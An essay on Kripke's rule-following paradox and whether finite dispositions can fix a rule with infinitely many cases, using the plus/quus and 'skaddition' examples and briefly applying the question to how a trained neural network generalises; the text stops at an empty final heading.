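# Can finite dispositions fix a rule for infinitely many cases? The infinity objection and what it means for trained models

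## What does it mean for a finite learner to fix an infinite rule?

Philosophers of language and mind ask what it is to follow a rule, such as a rule of arithmetic, or to use a word according to its meaning. The modern discussion goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and since 1982 much of it has focused on Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Part of the difficulty is that someone who has learned to add will work out only finitely many sums in her life, but addition has an answer for every pair of numbers. If she follows the rule for addition, something about her must connect her with all of those answers, and it is surprisingly hard to say what.

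### The pupil who adds two

In section 185 of the book, Wittgenstein describes a pupil who is learning to write out number series on command. Given the order "+1", he writes the natural numbers, and given "+2", he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. His teacher gives him exercises and tests up to 1000, and he passes. Then the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

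The teacher protests, but the pupil can't see the problem. He thought that was how he was meant to do it, and as far as he can tell he went on in the same way. Going back over the old examples doesn't help, because he got all of those right. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 each time until he reaches 1000, then 4 each time until he reaches 2000, then 6 until 3000, with the step growing again after every thousand. He compares the pupil to someone who, when another person points, looks from fingertip to wrist.

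The pupil's errors are perfectly regular, so carelessness doesn't explain them. His work up to 1000 fits both the teacher's rule and his own, so the teacher could not have told from the exercises which rule he was following. Longer exercises would only postpone the problem, since a pupil who passes every test up to 5000 might still depart from the teacher's rule at 5002. Wittgenstein asks how far a pupil must continue a series before the teacher may say he has mastered it, and replies that nobody can state a limit.

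The teacher might insist that she meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. But she had no thought of 1868 after 1866, or of 100036 after 100034, and she could not have thought of every step because there are infinitely many. A better answer is that she meant him to write the next but one number after every number he wrote, and that all the particular steps follow from this. Wittgenstein replies that the dispute is about what follows from that sentence at any given step, since the pupil could agree with it and still apply it in his own way.

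### Plus and quus

Wittgenstein's pupil actually goes wrong, at least by the teacher's lights. Kripke's example is stranger, because his speaker answers exactly as everyone else would.

Suppose a woman has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. (The figure is arbitrary. Everyone has handled finitely many numbers, so for everyone there is some number larger than all of them.) Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. His case rests on a function that Kripke calls quus, or quaddition, and writes with the sign ⊕. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out the definition:

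x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

56 ⊕ 56 is 112, the ordinary sum, while 57 ⊕ 1 is 5. Every answer the woman has given is correct for both plus and quus. The sceptic proposes that she has meant quus by "+" all along, and that she should answer 5 if she wants to keep using the sign as she has used it. A rule is "quus-like" if it agrees with the intended rule on all the cases so far but differs from it somewhere else. The pupil's version of "add 2" is also quus-like.

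Kripke calls the proposal wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, he argues, some fact about the woman must make it false, and he spends most of the sceptical part of his book looking for that fact and failing to find it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two senses in which 125 might be the correct answer to "68 + 57". The first is arithmetical. 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anybody means by their words, and the sceptic agrees. The second depends on what the learner means, since 125 is correct for her only if she uses "+" to stand for addition. The sceptic questions only this second sense, so what needs explaining is how she can mean addition by "+".

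The puzzle also arises without numbers. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen retells Kripke's case of the word "tabair", which applies to chairs at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and to tables everywhere else. If a speaker has never been to the Eiffel Tower, her past use of "table" is consistent with her meaning either table or tabair. She presumably didn't think about the Eiffel Tower when she learned the word.

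### Not a question about evidence

On the usual reading, the sceptic doubts whether there is any fact about what she meant, rather than whether she could know it. He lets her remember every past use of "+" perfectly and reason without a slip. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), he even grants her access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that could bear on the matter. If she still cannot produce one that picks out addition over quaddition, he concludes that there isn't one.

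Ordinary scepticism about knowledge concerns whether we can find out a fact, such as whether a coin in a locked box shows heads or tails. The coin shows one or the other even if nobody outside can tell which. Kripke's sceptic lets us examine everything about the learner for as long as we like, and asks what makes it true that she meant plus.

Hannah Ginsborg reads Kripke differently and holds that the argument is fundamentally about knowledge. On her reading, the sceptic challenges the woman's confidence that 125 fits her earlier uses, and if she cannot meet the challenge, she does not understand the sign and so means nothing by it. Alexander Miller defends the usual reading, on which talk of what she can or cannot justify is only a dramatic device. Verheggen contrasts the two readings at the start of her volume. The disagreement matters a great deal to anyone who wants to answer the sceptic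 outright, because Ginsborg thinks a person can know how to go on from her past uses without any account of what meaning consists in. It matters less for the question of infinity, since both readings leave open whether some fact about a finite person covers every sum.

The puzzle also differs from the problem of induction, which asks what justifies predictions from past cases to future ones. The two are easy to confuse because the word "grue" is used to illustrate both. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word, which applies to a thing if it is green before some chosen time and blue after. Until that time arrives, all the grass that anyone has seen fits "grue" just as well as "green". Ian Hacking's *On Kripke’s and Goodman’s Uses of ‘Grue’* (1993) discusses how Kripke himself distinguished the two problems. Goodman asked why nobody should predict that grass will go on being grue,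 and so turn blue, whereas Kripke asked who is to say that a speaker did not mean grue by "green" in the past. If she did, she ought now to call the sky green.

People can wait and look at the grass, but waiting doesn't settle what the woman means by "+". Even if she says 125 to the next thousand people who ask, the sceptic can reply that she has made the same mistake a thousand times, or that she has changed what she means without noticing. There will also still be larger numbers that she has not reached. Being certain that she will say 125 does not show that 125 is what her "+" required.

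### Why dispositions look like the answer

Here, a rule is a standard that determines the correct answer in every case it covers, including cases nobody has considered. Its extension is the full set of cases to which it correctly applies. For addition, this is every triple of two numbers and their sum, so (57, 68, 125) belongs to it and (57, 68, 5) does not. Quus also has an infinite extension. If the numbers start at 0, the two extensions share exactly 3,249 triples (57 times 57) and differ for every other pair of numbers.

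Boghossian (1989) stresses in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the debate published in *Mind*, that ordinary words cover endlessly many cases, just as arithmetic does. If someone means horse by "horse", there are endlessly many truths about where she would apply the word correctly. It would be correct for horses in Imperial Armenia or on Alpha Centauri, and incorrect for cows in either place.

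The woman's past answers form a finite set of triples. That set is contained in the extension of addition, but also in the extensions of quus and any number of other functions. If she answered more problems, the set would still be finite, so it would still fit many different functions.

What went through her mind does not fix the rule either. A formula may have occurred to her, or she may have felt that she suddenly understood. But Wittgenstein points out that the right formula might occur to someone who does not understand it. An explicit instruction, "engraved on my mind as on a slate" in Kripke's phrase, has the same problem as the teacher's "the next but one number", because the sceptic can reinterpret its words too. Boghossian treats it as common ground that neither past use nor inner experience fixes the rule. He considers Kripke's rejection of dispositions the controversial step.

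A disposition is what a thing would do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise. A glass that never leaves its cupboard is still fragile, because it would break if something struck it. Its fragility therefore involves more than what has happened to it. It also involves more than any list of possible blows, whether from a hammer, a stone floor or a thrown boot.

People have dispositions too. The woman had never met 68 + 57 before today, but if someone had asked her for the sum yesterday, she would presumably have said 125. Similarly, when the teacher claims to have known all along that 1002 comes after 1000, Wittgenstein takes her to mean roughly that she would have said "1002" if anyone had asked her then, and he does not doubt that. He compares it to a person's claim that she would have jumped into the water to rescue someone who had fallen in, when in fact nobody fell.

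Her disposition seems to show that she meant plus rather than quus. If she had meant quus, one would expect her to have been ready to answer 5, and she was not. Verheggen reports that Henry Jackman calls this reply "naïve", though it is naïve only in being what most people would say first. The dispositional account turns it into a theory on which following a rule, or meaning something by a word, consists in being disposed to respond in certain ways. Reiland (2024), in *Rule‐Following II*, calls this historically the most discussed answer to Kripke.

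Explaining meaning in terms of dispositions is appealing. Dispositions are ordinary properties that even salt and rubber have, and scientists can study them without first deciding what anybody means, so the explanation would not presuppose meaning. Most importantly, dispositions cover cases that never come up, which the record of past answers does not. Kripke still rejected the account, partly because he thought that a finite being's dispositions also cover only finitely many cases, though more than its past answers do.

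People who speak of a disposition often mean a state of some apparatus, perhaps the brain, that explains the behaviour. Wittgenstein says in the *Philosophical Investigations* that there should then be two separate criteria for that state: what the apparatus does and how it is constructed. We can apply both to the glass, by hitting it or by studying its structure, but the teacher has only the pupil's behaviour to go on.

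### The same question about a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. To train one to add, engineers gather examples of sums paired with their right answers. The program produces an output for each sum, and the training procedure measures how far that output is from the right answer, then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated many times across all the examples. After training stops, the weights stay fixed. From then on, the weights and the program that runs them determine the output for every input, including sums that were not among the examples. Some new inputs closely resemble the examples, while others are of a kind the examples did not include, such as numbers with more digits than any in training. Researchers call this second group out-of-distribution inputs.

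Like the pupil, a network passes a finite course of exercises and then faces an unlimited range of further cases. Wittgenstein imagines people whom a trainer uses as reading-machines, and an objector who says that with a better knowledge of the brain, one could look inside and see the moment when training set up "the reading connexion". Wittgenstein replies by asking what the objector actually knows about such things. In 1953 people knew very little about the brain, but engineers can know every weight in a network exactly, which makes the network a cleaner case.

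Suppose engineers train a network on sums in which both numbers are below 57, and it gets every one right. Has it learned plus or quus, and what about the network makes that so? People conflate three questions here.

The engineers chose the training examples with addition in mind, but the examples are a finite list of triples, and quus fits that list too. The examples alone therefore cannot have determined how the network continues beyond them.

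A trained network's weights and program determine what it will output for 68 and 57 before anyone types the numbers in, whereas the list of examples it was trained on doesn't specify an output for that pair. It is a separate question how far the weights and program also determine outputs for numbers too long for the machine to hold, or for a machine that overheats and fails. Wittgenstein noticed that people speak of a machine's movements as if they were in it from the start, and forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt.

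*What makes an answer correct?* Suppose the network outputs 5. The engineers wanted addition, so they will call that an error, but someone who wanted quus would call it correct. If the output were 125, these judgments would be reversed. In both cases, the network's weights determine the output. Similarly, the pupil did what he was disposed to do when he wrote 1004, and his teacher marked it wrong. A fuller description of his dispositions would show why he wrote it. The dispositional account has to establish that such a description would also show that she was right to mark it wrong.

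## Why might dispositions fall short of the rule?

If dispositions settle what a speaker means, someone who is ready to answer 125 to 68 + 57 does not mean quus. Kripke objects that the sceptic can switch to larger numbers, because people don't live long enough to have a disposition about every sum.

### The account and the objection

*A Critique of Kripke’s Finitude Argument* spells out the account that Kripke attacks. In slightly different words, a speaker means addition by "+" in virtue of the following fact:

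For any numbers p, q and r, she is disposed to answer r when asked for p + q if and only if r is the sum of p and q.

The phrase "if, and only if" means that she must be disposed to give the sum every time and must never be disposed to give any other answer. A wrong answer violates both conditions. The infinity objection is about cases where she gives no answer, which violates only the first condition.

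On this account, we are also supposed to "read off" from her dispositions which function she means. A dispositionalist therefore can't start by assuming she means addition and use that to excuse the cases that don't fit.

Kripke writes that "not only my actual performance, but also the totality of my dispositions, is finite". Faced with a big enough sum, he might shrug, or die of old age before the questioner had finished asking. His argument, from pages 26 to 28 of his book, can be set out like this:

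1. If the dispositional account is right, anyone who means addition by "+" is disposed to answer every addition problem with the sum.
2. There are addition problems with numbers of every length.
3. Some numbers are so long that the speaker would die before she had heard them, let alone added them.
4. If she would die or give up before answering a problem, she has no disposition to answer it with the sum.
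5. So there are addition problems that she is not disposed to answer with the sum (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So if the dispositional account is right, she does not mean addition by "+" (from 1 and 5).
7. But she does mean addition by "+".

Conclusion: the dispositional account is wrong.

Kripke's sceptic can't assert premise 7 himself, because he ends up denying that there is any such fact about her. He takes it from the dispositionalist, who has to accept that she means addition in order to explain how she does.

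Premises 2 and 3 are hard to dispute, so most replies target premise 1 or premise 4. Some philosophers reject premise 1 because they think the account should require less of her. She might only need to get manageable sums right, or to have the dispositions for a few small steps that she can repeat, such as adding two digits and carrying. Paul Horwich rejects it for a different reason. According to *A Critique of Kripke’s Finitude Argument*, he thinks that meaning can consist in dispositions even if nobody can read a word's extension off them, and that Kripke had no right to demand otherwise.

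The reply to premise 4 is that a thing can have a disposition even if it is always prevented from showing it. On this view, her death prevents her from showing her disposition to give the sum, but doesn't mean that she lacks it. Boghossian defends a reply of this kind. Another reply is that the premises, even if true, may raise a problem about infinity rather than about meaning in particular.

### A number too long to hear

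If someone read digits to the woman at one per second from birth, without pausing, she would have heard about 2.5 billion by her eightieth birthday. A number with three billion digits would take 95 years, or about 143 years if she slept eight hours a night. She would also have to listen to the other number and then add the two.

Now consider this function:

x ∗ y = x + y, if x and y each have at most three billion digits

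x ∗ y = 5, otherwise

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a function of this kind, called "skaddition", which differs from addition once the numbers are too large for us to have any disposition to add them. The version here uses a fixed threshold instead, so its definition refers only to numbers, not to dispositions.

The woman can answer only after hearing both numbers to the end, so neither number in any question she would ever answer has more than three billion digits. Addition and skaddition have the same value for all such numbers, so no answer she has given, or would give if asked, is correct for one function and incorrect for the other. The two functions agree on a huge but finite number of pairs (a 1 followed by six billion zeros, if 0 is included among the numbers), and they disagree on all the infinitely many others.

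She wouldn't answer the very long sums at all, so she wouldn't say 5, and her dispositions therefore don't show that she means skaddition. They best fit a third function that has no value for very long numbers. This doesn't help the dispositionalist much, because the sceptic only needed to show that her dispositions give no reason to pick addition over skaddition.

People can name some gigantic numbers in shorthand. If someone asked her to add 10^4,000,000,000 to itself, she would presumably say "2 × 10^4,000,000,000", whereas skaddition gives 5. But the sceptic can change his function so that it differs from addition only for pairs that she could not take in under any description. Such pairs must exist, because she can take in only finitely many descriptions in a lifetime. For simplicity, we can ignore shorthand and suppose that questioners read out every digit.

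Skaddition is also a problem for the proposal that she only needs to get manageable sums right. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* calls Kripke's version of the account a straw man, because it requires something impossible of speakers. Under the paper's replacement, she only has to be disposed to give the sum for numbers she could in principle grasp, but addition must also be the simplest function that fits these limited dispositions.

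This blocks the numbered argument, since premise 1 is no longer true of the account. But the account now depends on the clause about simplicity. Without it, a speaker who satisfied the condition for meaning addition would also satisfy the matching condition for meaning skaddition. Her dispositions rule out some functions, and what she means is the simplest of those that remain. Kripke considered simplicity as a separate candidate for the fact that determines what she means, and rejected it. A dispositionalist who relies on it needs to explain why the simplest function should be the one she means, and not just the one an observer would find easiest to attribute to her.

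### Finitely many dispositions, or finitely many answers?

When Kripke says that the totality of his dispositions is finite, he could mean either that he has only finitely many dispositions or that his dispositions, however many there are, yield answers in only finitely many cases. People easily confuse these claims, and the argument works only with the second.

A single disposition can cover infinitely many cases. If a glass would break under any force above 50 newtons, it would break under each of the infinitely many forces between 50 and 60. So even if the woman had only a few dispositions, one of them might be to answer any addition problem with the sum, which would cover all of addition.

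It isn't clear how to count dispositions. We could say that someone who can add has a single disposition to add, or a separate disposition for each sum, and the choice doesn't seem to affect anything about addition.

For the same reason, the argument needs the claim that there are sums she would not answer if asked, and not only the claim that she is finite. Boghossian summarises Kripke as arguing that her dispositions are finite because they belong to a finite being that exists for a finite time, but the glass is finite in the same way. Kripke supplies the claim about sums when he talks about shrugging and dying of old age.

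Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, states the objection that a speaker's dispositions cover "only a finite segment of the total function". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that the claim is that she has no dispositions for the remaining cases, not that we can't find out what they are.

### Van Inwagen's pocket calculator

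Peter van Inwagen also thinks a person's dispositions cover only finitely many cases. According to *Dispositions, Rule-Following, and Infinity*, his paper *There Is No Such Thing as Addition* (1992) compares them to the finite set of answers a pocket calculator can give.

A calculator that handles whole numbers of up to eight digits can take 10^16 pairs of numbers as input. For about half of them, the sum is too long for the display, so the calculator shows an error. Someone could eventually list every answer it can give, and the list would fit both addition and any number of quus-like functions. If van Inwagen is right, the same is true of a person, though the list would be longer.

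*Dispositions, Rule-Following, and Infinity* objects that this confuses a capacity with the answers it can actually produce. A person can work out any sum *given enough time*, much as salt will dissolve whenever someone puts it in water. The person adds the digits in the right-hand column, carries if necessary, and moves left until no columns remain. This method works for any number of columns. But a calculator with an eight-place display could not add every pair of numbers however long it ran, because more time would not give the display more places.

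The point about time seems right, but it doesn't separate people from calculators as neatly as the paper suggests. The woman needs somewhere to write as well as more time. At 3,000 digits to a page, a three-billion-digit number fills a million pages. If we allow her a million extra pages, it is hard to see why we shouldn't allow the calculator extra storage. Its circuits also work on digits and carries, and an engineer could have them continue in the same way if there were more places to put the results. Whether either of them "can" add the longer numbers then depends on what extra equipment we allow them, and the same question comes up when philosophers appeal to a longer life or a larger brain.

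The calculator is still a useful comparison because its answers alone reveal little about how it works. Another device could store all of the calculator's answers in a table and give the same answer to every problem a user could enter, without doing any addition. Someone who thinks that only one of the devices has the capacity to add must be relying on how they work, not just on the answers they would give.

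### Mistakes, and what she ought to say

Kripke has two other objections to the dispositional account. One is that people are disposed to make mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who is disposed to answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6, and 12 to 6 + 7. We want to say that she means addition and makes mistakes. But if we have to infer what she means from her answers, we must conclude that she means some other function and answers correctly.

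The other objection concerns what she *ought* to say. If she means addition, she should answer 125 to 68 + 57, whether or not she does. A disposition is only a fact about what she would answer. Kripke thought nearly all the objections to the dispositional account came down to this one.

Philosophers disagree about how to group the problems of infinity, mistakes and normativity. Guardo puts infinity and mistakes together and treats normativity, the question of what a speaker ought to say, separately. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead groups mistakes with normativity. Reinikainen (2024), in *Kripke against Kripkenstein*, treats the problem of mistakes as a corollary of the problem of infinity. Suppose someone who sets an intelligence test with the series 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue it forever. She might still make a mistake, so even an endless series of her answers would not settle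 which function she had in mind.

Guardo's grouping seems the most useful here. It puts infinity and mistakes together because both concern whether her dispositions match the extension of addition. Her answers could be missing or wrong. The normativity objection would remain even if the match were perfect, because someone who lived forever and never slipped would still only be disposed to say certain things. Boghossian is not convinced that this is a further problem. He asks what problem would remain if a theory could pick out exactly the right dispositions without first assuming what her words mean, and he thinks nobody can settle this without looking at a particular theory.

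All three problems arise together in long sums. Suppose that the woman makes one slip per thousand columns on average, that slips occur independently, and that any slip makes the answer wrong. Once a sum has about 700 columns, which would take her only twelve minutes at one column per second, she is more likely to get it wrong than right. At ten thousand columns, her chance of a correct answer is about 1 in 22,000. Her answers stop matching addition at lengths millions of times shorter than the longest sum she could finish in her lifetime.

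A dispositionalist might respond by counting only the answers that the person adding would settle on after checking her work. That would help a lot with a 700-column sum. But checking takes time, and she already lacks time for the longest sums. If both numbers have a billion digits and are already written out in front of her, one pass through the columns takes almost 32 years at one column per second. Checking once brings the total to 63 years, and checking twice brings it to 95. She would therefore run out of time to check her answers on sums well short of three billion digits.

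Kripke lists computational error and finite capacity together as things that may leave a speaker not disposed to respond as she should. Calling a wrong digit a mistake, or her death halfway through a sum an interruption, is natural but already assumes that she was trying to add. If she had meant a function with unusual values at 700 digits, her answer might have been correct. If she had meant one with no values for very long numbers, there would have been no answer for her to reach. Someone who wants to read the function off her dispositions therefore has to start with her answers and silences, without yet calling any of them failures.

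## Is the objection about rules, or only about infinity?

Kripke's main example is a rule with infinitely many cases, and his objection seems to depend on that choice. If a rule had only a few cases and someone was disposed to answer all of them, the sceptic couldn't point to a case that her dispositions leave unanswered. One reply, associated with Colin McGinn's *Wittgenstein on Meaning* (1984), is therefore that the objection raises a special problem about infinity. On this view, the objection may show that a finite person's dispositions can't match an infinite function, but it doesn't show that meaning can't consist in dispositions or capacities.

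If this is right, the sceptic has a problem, because his conclusion covers every word, not just "+". Summerton (1997), in *Some Remarks on McGinn and the Meaning Sceptic*, points out that such a sweeping conclusion needs a paradox that applies to more than the names of mathematical functions.

### A rule with 144 cases

On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. We can write this as 9 + 5 = 2 and treat adding hours as its own rule, which uses only the numbers from 1 to 12 and so covers 144 questions. At ten seconds each, the woman from Kripke's example could answer all of them in 24 minutes.

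Suppose she has answered every question except 11 + 8, for which the correct answer is 7. The sceptic proposes that she has been following a quus-like rule, which agrees with clock addition on the other 143 questions but gives 5 for this one. Her past answers fit both rules, but if she is disposed to say 7, her dispositions fit only clock addition. The infinity objection doesn't apply here, because the sceptic would need to appeal to longer sums and there are none.

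Kripke's other objections apply even to a rule with finitely many cases, such as addition on a 12-hour clock. If someone adding 8 hours to 11 o'clock always counts 11 as the first hour, she will answer 6 instead of 7, and her dispositions will perfectly fit some other rule. Even if she answers 7, we would still want to know why she *ought* to.

McGinn himself extends the sceptic's puzzle to words outside arithmetic. Summerton describes his example of the name "Kripke", which a speaker has used only finitely often. The sceptic suggests that it refers to "Kripnam", that is, to Kripke before some time t and to the philosopher Hilary Putnam afterwards. The speaker's dispositions may not rule this out, because after t she might be disposed to mistake Putnam for Kripke. This is the problem of mistakes again, and it would arise even if she only ever met a dozen people.

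McGinn thought that a causal link might do better, since the speaker's use of the name traces back to Kripke and not to Putnam. Summerton replies that before t, anything causally linked to Kripke is equally linked to Kripnam, so the link doesn't determine which of the two the name refers to. Whoever is right about names, the sceptic evidently has arguments that don't depend on large numbers.

The sceptic could also reintroduce unreachable cases for clock addition by saying that the woman's rule matches it until the year 3000 and gives 12 for every question after that. She will be dead by then, so she has no answers to give. The natural response is that "9 + 5" is the same question in any year, and that she is disposed to answer it with 2. I think most people would find this convincing, but it assumes that the date makes no difference to her rule, which the sceptic denies.

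### Too many cases, or cases that take too long?

The rule for adding whole numbers of up to twenty digits covers 10^40 pairs, since there are 10^20 such numbers, counting 0. Answering one question a second, day and night, the woman would need about 4 × 10^30 lifetimes of eighty years to finish.

But each of these sums is easy. Given any pair, she would work out the answer with a pencil in about a minute. She therefore has a disposition for every case, although she will display only a tiny fraction of them. (At one slip per thousand columns, she would get about one sum in fifty wrong, but that belongs to the separate problem of mistakes.) The infinity objection fails here for the same reason it fails for the clock.

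A rule for adding numbers of up to four billion digits covers only finitely many cases, but hearing and adding two of the longest numbers would take a person about 380 years. So Kripke's objection applies to this rule just as it does to addition.

The objection does not apply to every rule that covers infinitely many cases. Suppose a speaker calls a stick "long" if it measures more than a metre. There are infinitely many possible lengths between 1.1 and 2 metres, and she would call a stick of any of those lengths "long" if someone showed it to her.

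So the problem is that our dispositions don't extend to every case the rule covers, and infinity is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. This fits Kripke's own explanation, which *A Critique of Kripke’s Finitude Argument* quotes, that some pairs of numbers are "simply too large for my mind".

Infinity does make the problem harder to solve for a dispositionalist who wants to fill in the missing answers by imagining a longer life. A sleepless life of 400 years would be enough for any sum under the four-billion-digit rule. With addition, each sum needs only a finite life, but no single finite life is long enough for all of them.

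### Horses on Alpha Centauri

Boghossian thinks the objection, if it works at all, applies to ordinary words as well as to arithmetic. On a simple dispositional theory, "horse" means whatever property the speaker is disposed to apply it to. If that property is being a horse, she should be disposed to apply the word to all horses, including those too distant or too long dead for her to encounter. But it seems that nobody can have dispositions towards things that are completely inaccessible. Her dispositions would then fit "nearby horse" as well as they fit "horse". Boghossian sets out this argument on Kripke's behalf and ends up rejecting it. Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, also states the problem for words in general, whose extensions he calls "indefinite (or infinite)".

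Presumably only finitely many horses have ever lived. The ones on Alpha Centauri are a problem because they are so far away that a probe travelling at the speed of Voyager 1 would take more than 70,000 years to reach them. Anyone who wants to confine the problem to mathematics therefore needs to find a relevant difference between a distant horse and a very long sum.

One difference is that someone could bring the horse closer to the speaker without changing what it is, and she would then call it a horse. Nobody can shorten a three-billion-digit number for her in the same way, because a shorter number would be a different number.

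The sceptic can reply by defining "nearby" as "within a light year of the Earth". A horse brought to her would then be nearby, and her answer wouldn't distinguish between the two meanings, so she has to go to the horse. But no law of nature rules out a ship that makes the trip in ten years. If she arrived in good health and saw an animal just like the ones at home, she would presumably call it a horse, and nothing about her eyes, memory or concentration would have to change. This is much like sending her to Paris to find out whether she means table or tabair. Horses in Imperial Armenia are harder, since no ship travels into the past, but again we only have to imagine her there with the abilities she already has.

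This is probably the best response available to McGinn's side. The cases of "horse" that a speaker can't reach are far away, but they would be no harder for her to judge than the ones she can reach. A sum with three billion digits would be harder, because someone would have to keep her alive and attentive for centuries.

Even so, the response doesn't confine the problem entirely to arithmetic. English sentences can be any length, so "grammatical" applies to sentences that nobody could live long enough to finish reading. A melody can also be too long for anyone to hear in full. More accurately, the problem arises wherever the cases can grow without limit.

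*A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* argues that only words governed by a procedure of calculation have extensions that are settled in advance. On this view, biologists decide whether something is a horse, and a speaker means what they mean by "horse" as long as her use conforms to theirs. There is then no settled fact about whether an unexamined animal is a horse, so her dispositions cannot fail to match one. This would make arithmetic special, but it would also mean that "horse" has no rule in the sense of a standard that covers cases nobody has considered. Most people think that an animal could be a horse even if no biologist ever heard of it.

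### How many ways can a glass break?

Another reply is that Kripke's objection proves too much. If a finite thing's dispositions could cover only finitely many cases, nothing about a glass would make it fragile rather than fragile only up to some limit. Simon Blackburn used the comparison with fragility against Kripke in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984).

The same goes for character. A brave person would stand firm in endlessly many dangers. She will never face most of them, and she could not face some, such as the siege of Carthage. If Kripke's reasoning ruled out meaning, it would rule out bravery too.

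Kripke's defenders have a good reply. The glass, as it is now, could be struck by any one ordinary blow, but not by all of them, because it breaks only once. In this way it is like the woman with her twenty-digit sums, any one of which she could answer. But she couldn't answer a three-billion-digit sum even if it were the only question anyone ever asked her. The glass therefore shows that a finite thing can have a disposition with endlessly many possible displays, but not that anything has a disposition it could never last long enough to display.

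Some blows are impossible for the glass. Some galaxies are receding so quickly that nothing leaving the Earth today could ever reach them, so this glass could never be struck by a hammer there. People would still say that it would break if it were, because they don't think its breaking depends on which galaxy it is in. This makes the glass like the distant horse, so it still differs from a long sum in the way described above.

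A slower process gives a closer comparison. Suppose a river wears away a millimetre of rock every century, and the rock is a kilometre thick. The river would take a hundred million years to cut through it, but the rock will sink into the Earth's mantle and melt long before then. As with a long sum, displaying the disposition in full would take longer than the thing that has it will exist. It still seems reasonable for a geologist to say that the river would have cut all the way through if the rock had lasted.

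The woman still differs from the rock, because her limits belong to the same body and brain that do the adding. She would lose her place or her concentration long before she died of old age. The rock's destruction comes from outside and has little to do with how it wears away. Boghossian treats her death on the way to Alpha Centauri as another kind of interference, but he accepts that nobody can yet prove that people have infinite dispositions. The comparison with fragility doesn't prove it either, though it does remove the easiest argument that people couldn't have them.

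### Understanding as an ability

McGinn prefers to talk about capacities, which he distinguishes from dispositions, and complains that Kripke overlooked them. Boghossian's 1989 review of *Wittgenstein on Meaning* quotes McGinn's reading of Wittgenstein, that understanding consists in "the fact of having an ability to use signs". *Wittgenstein on Meaning, ASM Volume 1*, a short review on McGinn's website, reports that he broadly agreed with the position he found in Wittgenstein but wanted to keep the idea that understanding causes people to use signs as they do.

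A disposition concerns what someone would do, while a capacity concerns what she can do. A strong swimmer may be able to swim in cold water but be disposed to stay out of it. A woman who shrugs at a tedious sum may likewise be able to work it out, and an occasional wrong digit doesn't show that she can't add. Shrugs and slips are therefore less of a problem for an account based on capacities than for one based on dispositions.

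Death is still as much of a problem as before. A pianist on a desert island can play the piano in the sense that she has the skill, but not in the sense that she has a piano to play. Similarly, the woman can add three-billion-digit numbers in the sense that she has learned everything she needs, but she can't live long enough to do it. McGinn's view needs the first sense. The sceptic will then ask why her skill is the ability to add, and not the ability to compute skaddition, which gives 5 once the numbers pass three billion digits. Every calculation she could live to finish would be correct for both, so calling her skill "the ability to add" assumes an answer to his question.

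Boghossian objects to the view on other grounds. In his *Mind* survey, he says McGinn prefers capacities because McGinn misunderstands what Kripke meant by calling meaning normative. McGinn takes the issue to be whether someone means the same by a word now as she did earlier. Boghossian thinks the issue is which uses of the word are correct given what she means by it at the time, and that question arises for capacities as much as for dispositions. In the review, he adds that Kripke's Wittgenstein also connects meaning with ability, but only as grounds for saying that somebody understands. The connection counts against Kripke only if understanding *consists* in the ability.

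McGinn himself later rejected a view of this kind. In *Fodor on Concept Possession*, an undated post on his website, he writes that knowing what a word means is not an ability to use it, since a person may know the meaning but be unable to speak. He now thinks of a concept as a mental representation, which makes various abilities possible but isn't identical to any of them. This may well be an improvement, but it doesn't help with the long sums, because something must still make the woman's mental representation one of addition and not of skaddition.

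### What the sceptic would lose

Gitsoulis (2008), in *A Critique of Saul Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, counts four objections that Kripke makes to the dispositional theory. Three concern infinity, mistakes and what the speaker ought to say, and the fourth is that the theory can't describe the right dispositions without presupposing what she means. If McGinn's side is right, the infinity objection no longer supports a general scepticism about meaning. The sceptic would have to rely on the other three, all of which he can raise even about a rule with 144 cases.

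The dispositionalist could say that a speaker's dispositions cover all of clock addition, and perhaps that they cover "horse", but she would still have no account of ordinary addition, which billions of people appear to have learned. Nobody could learn ordinary addition by memorising a table of answers, as someone could with the 144 answers of clock addition, so something other than a list of answers has to connect people who learn it with the sums they will never hear.

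One candidate is people's acceptance of general statements. The woman would presumably agree that adding 1 to a number always gives a larger number, which is true of addition but false of skaddition. The sentence takes only a few seconds to say, so she can easily be disposed to accept it. But the sceptic can ask what she means by "always". She has only ever applied the word to numbers she could take in, so she could mean "always, up to three billion digits".

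## Would answers under ideal conditions fill the gap?

The woman can't answer a three-billion-digit sum because her life is too short and her memory and attention are too limited. A dispositionalist can reply that these limits have little to do with what she means by "+". On this view, she would surely work out the sum if she had enough time, a good enough memory and no distractions, as she does with 68 + 57.

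This reply relies on an idealisation, which describes what a thing would do without errors or limits such as finite memory and lifespan. It adds a clause to the dispositional account, so that the woman only has to be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers *if conditions are ideal*.

Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, points out that the new clause must do two things. It must remove mistakes from the sums she can already take in, and a good night's sleep and a quiet room might be enough for that. It must also supply answers to sums that are too long for her even then. Since no finite life is long enough for every sum, her life and memory must either grow with the question or be unlimited from the start. The clause would still have to remove mistakes, because a longer life also gives her more time to make them.

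### The enlarged brain

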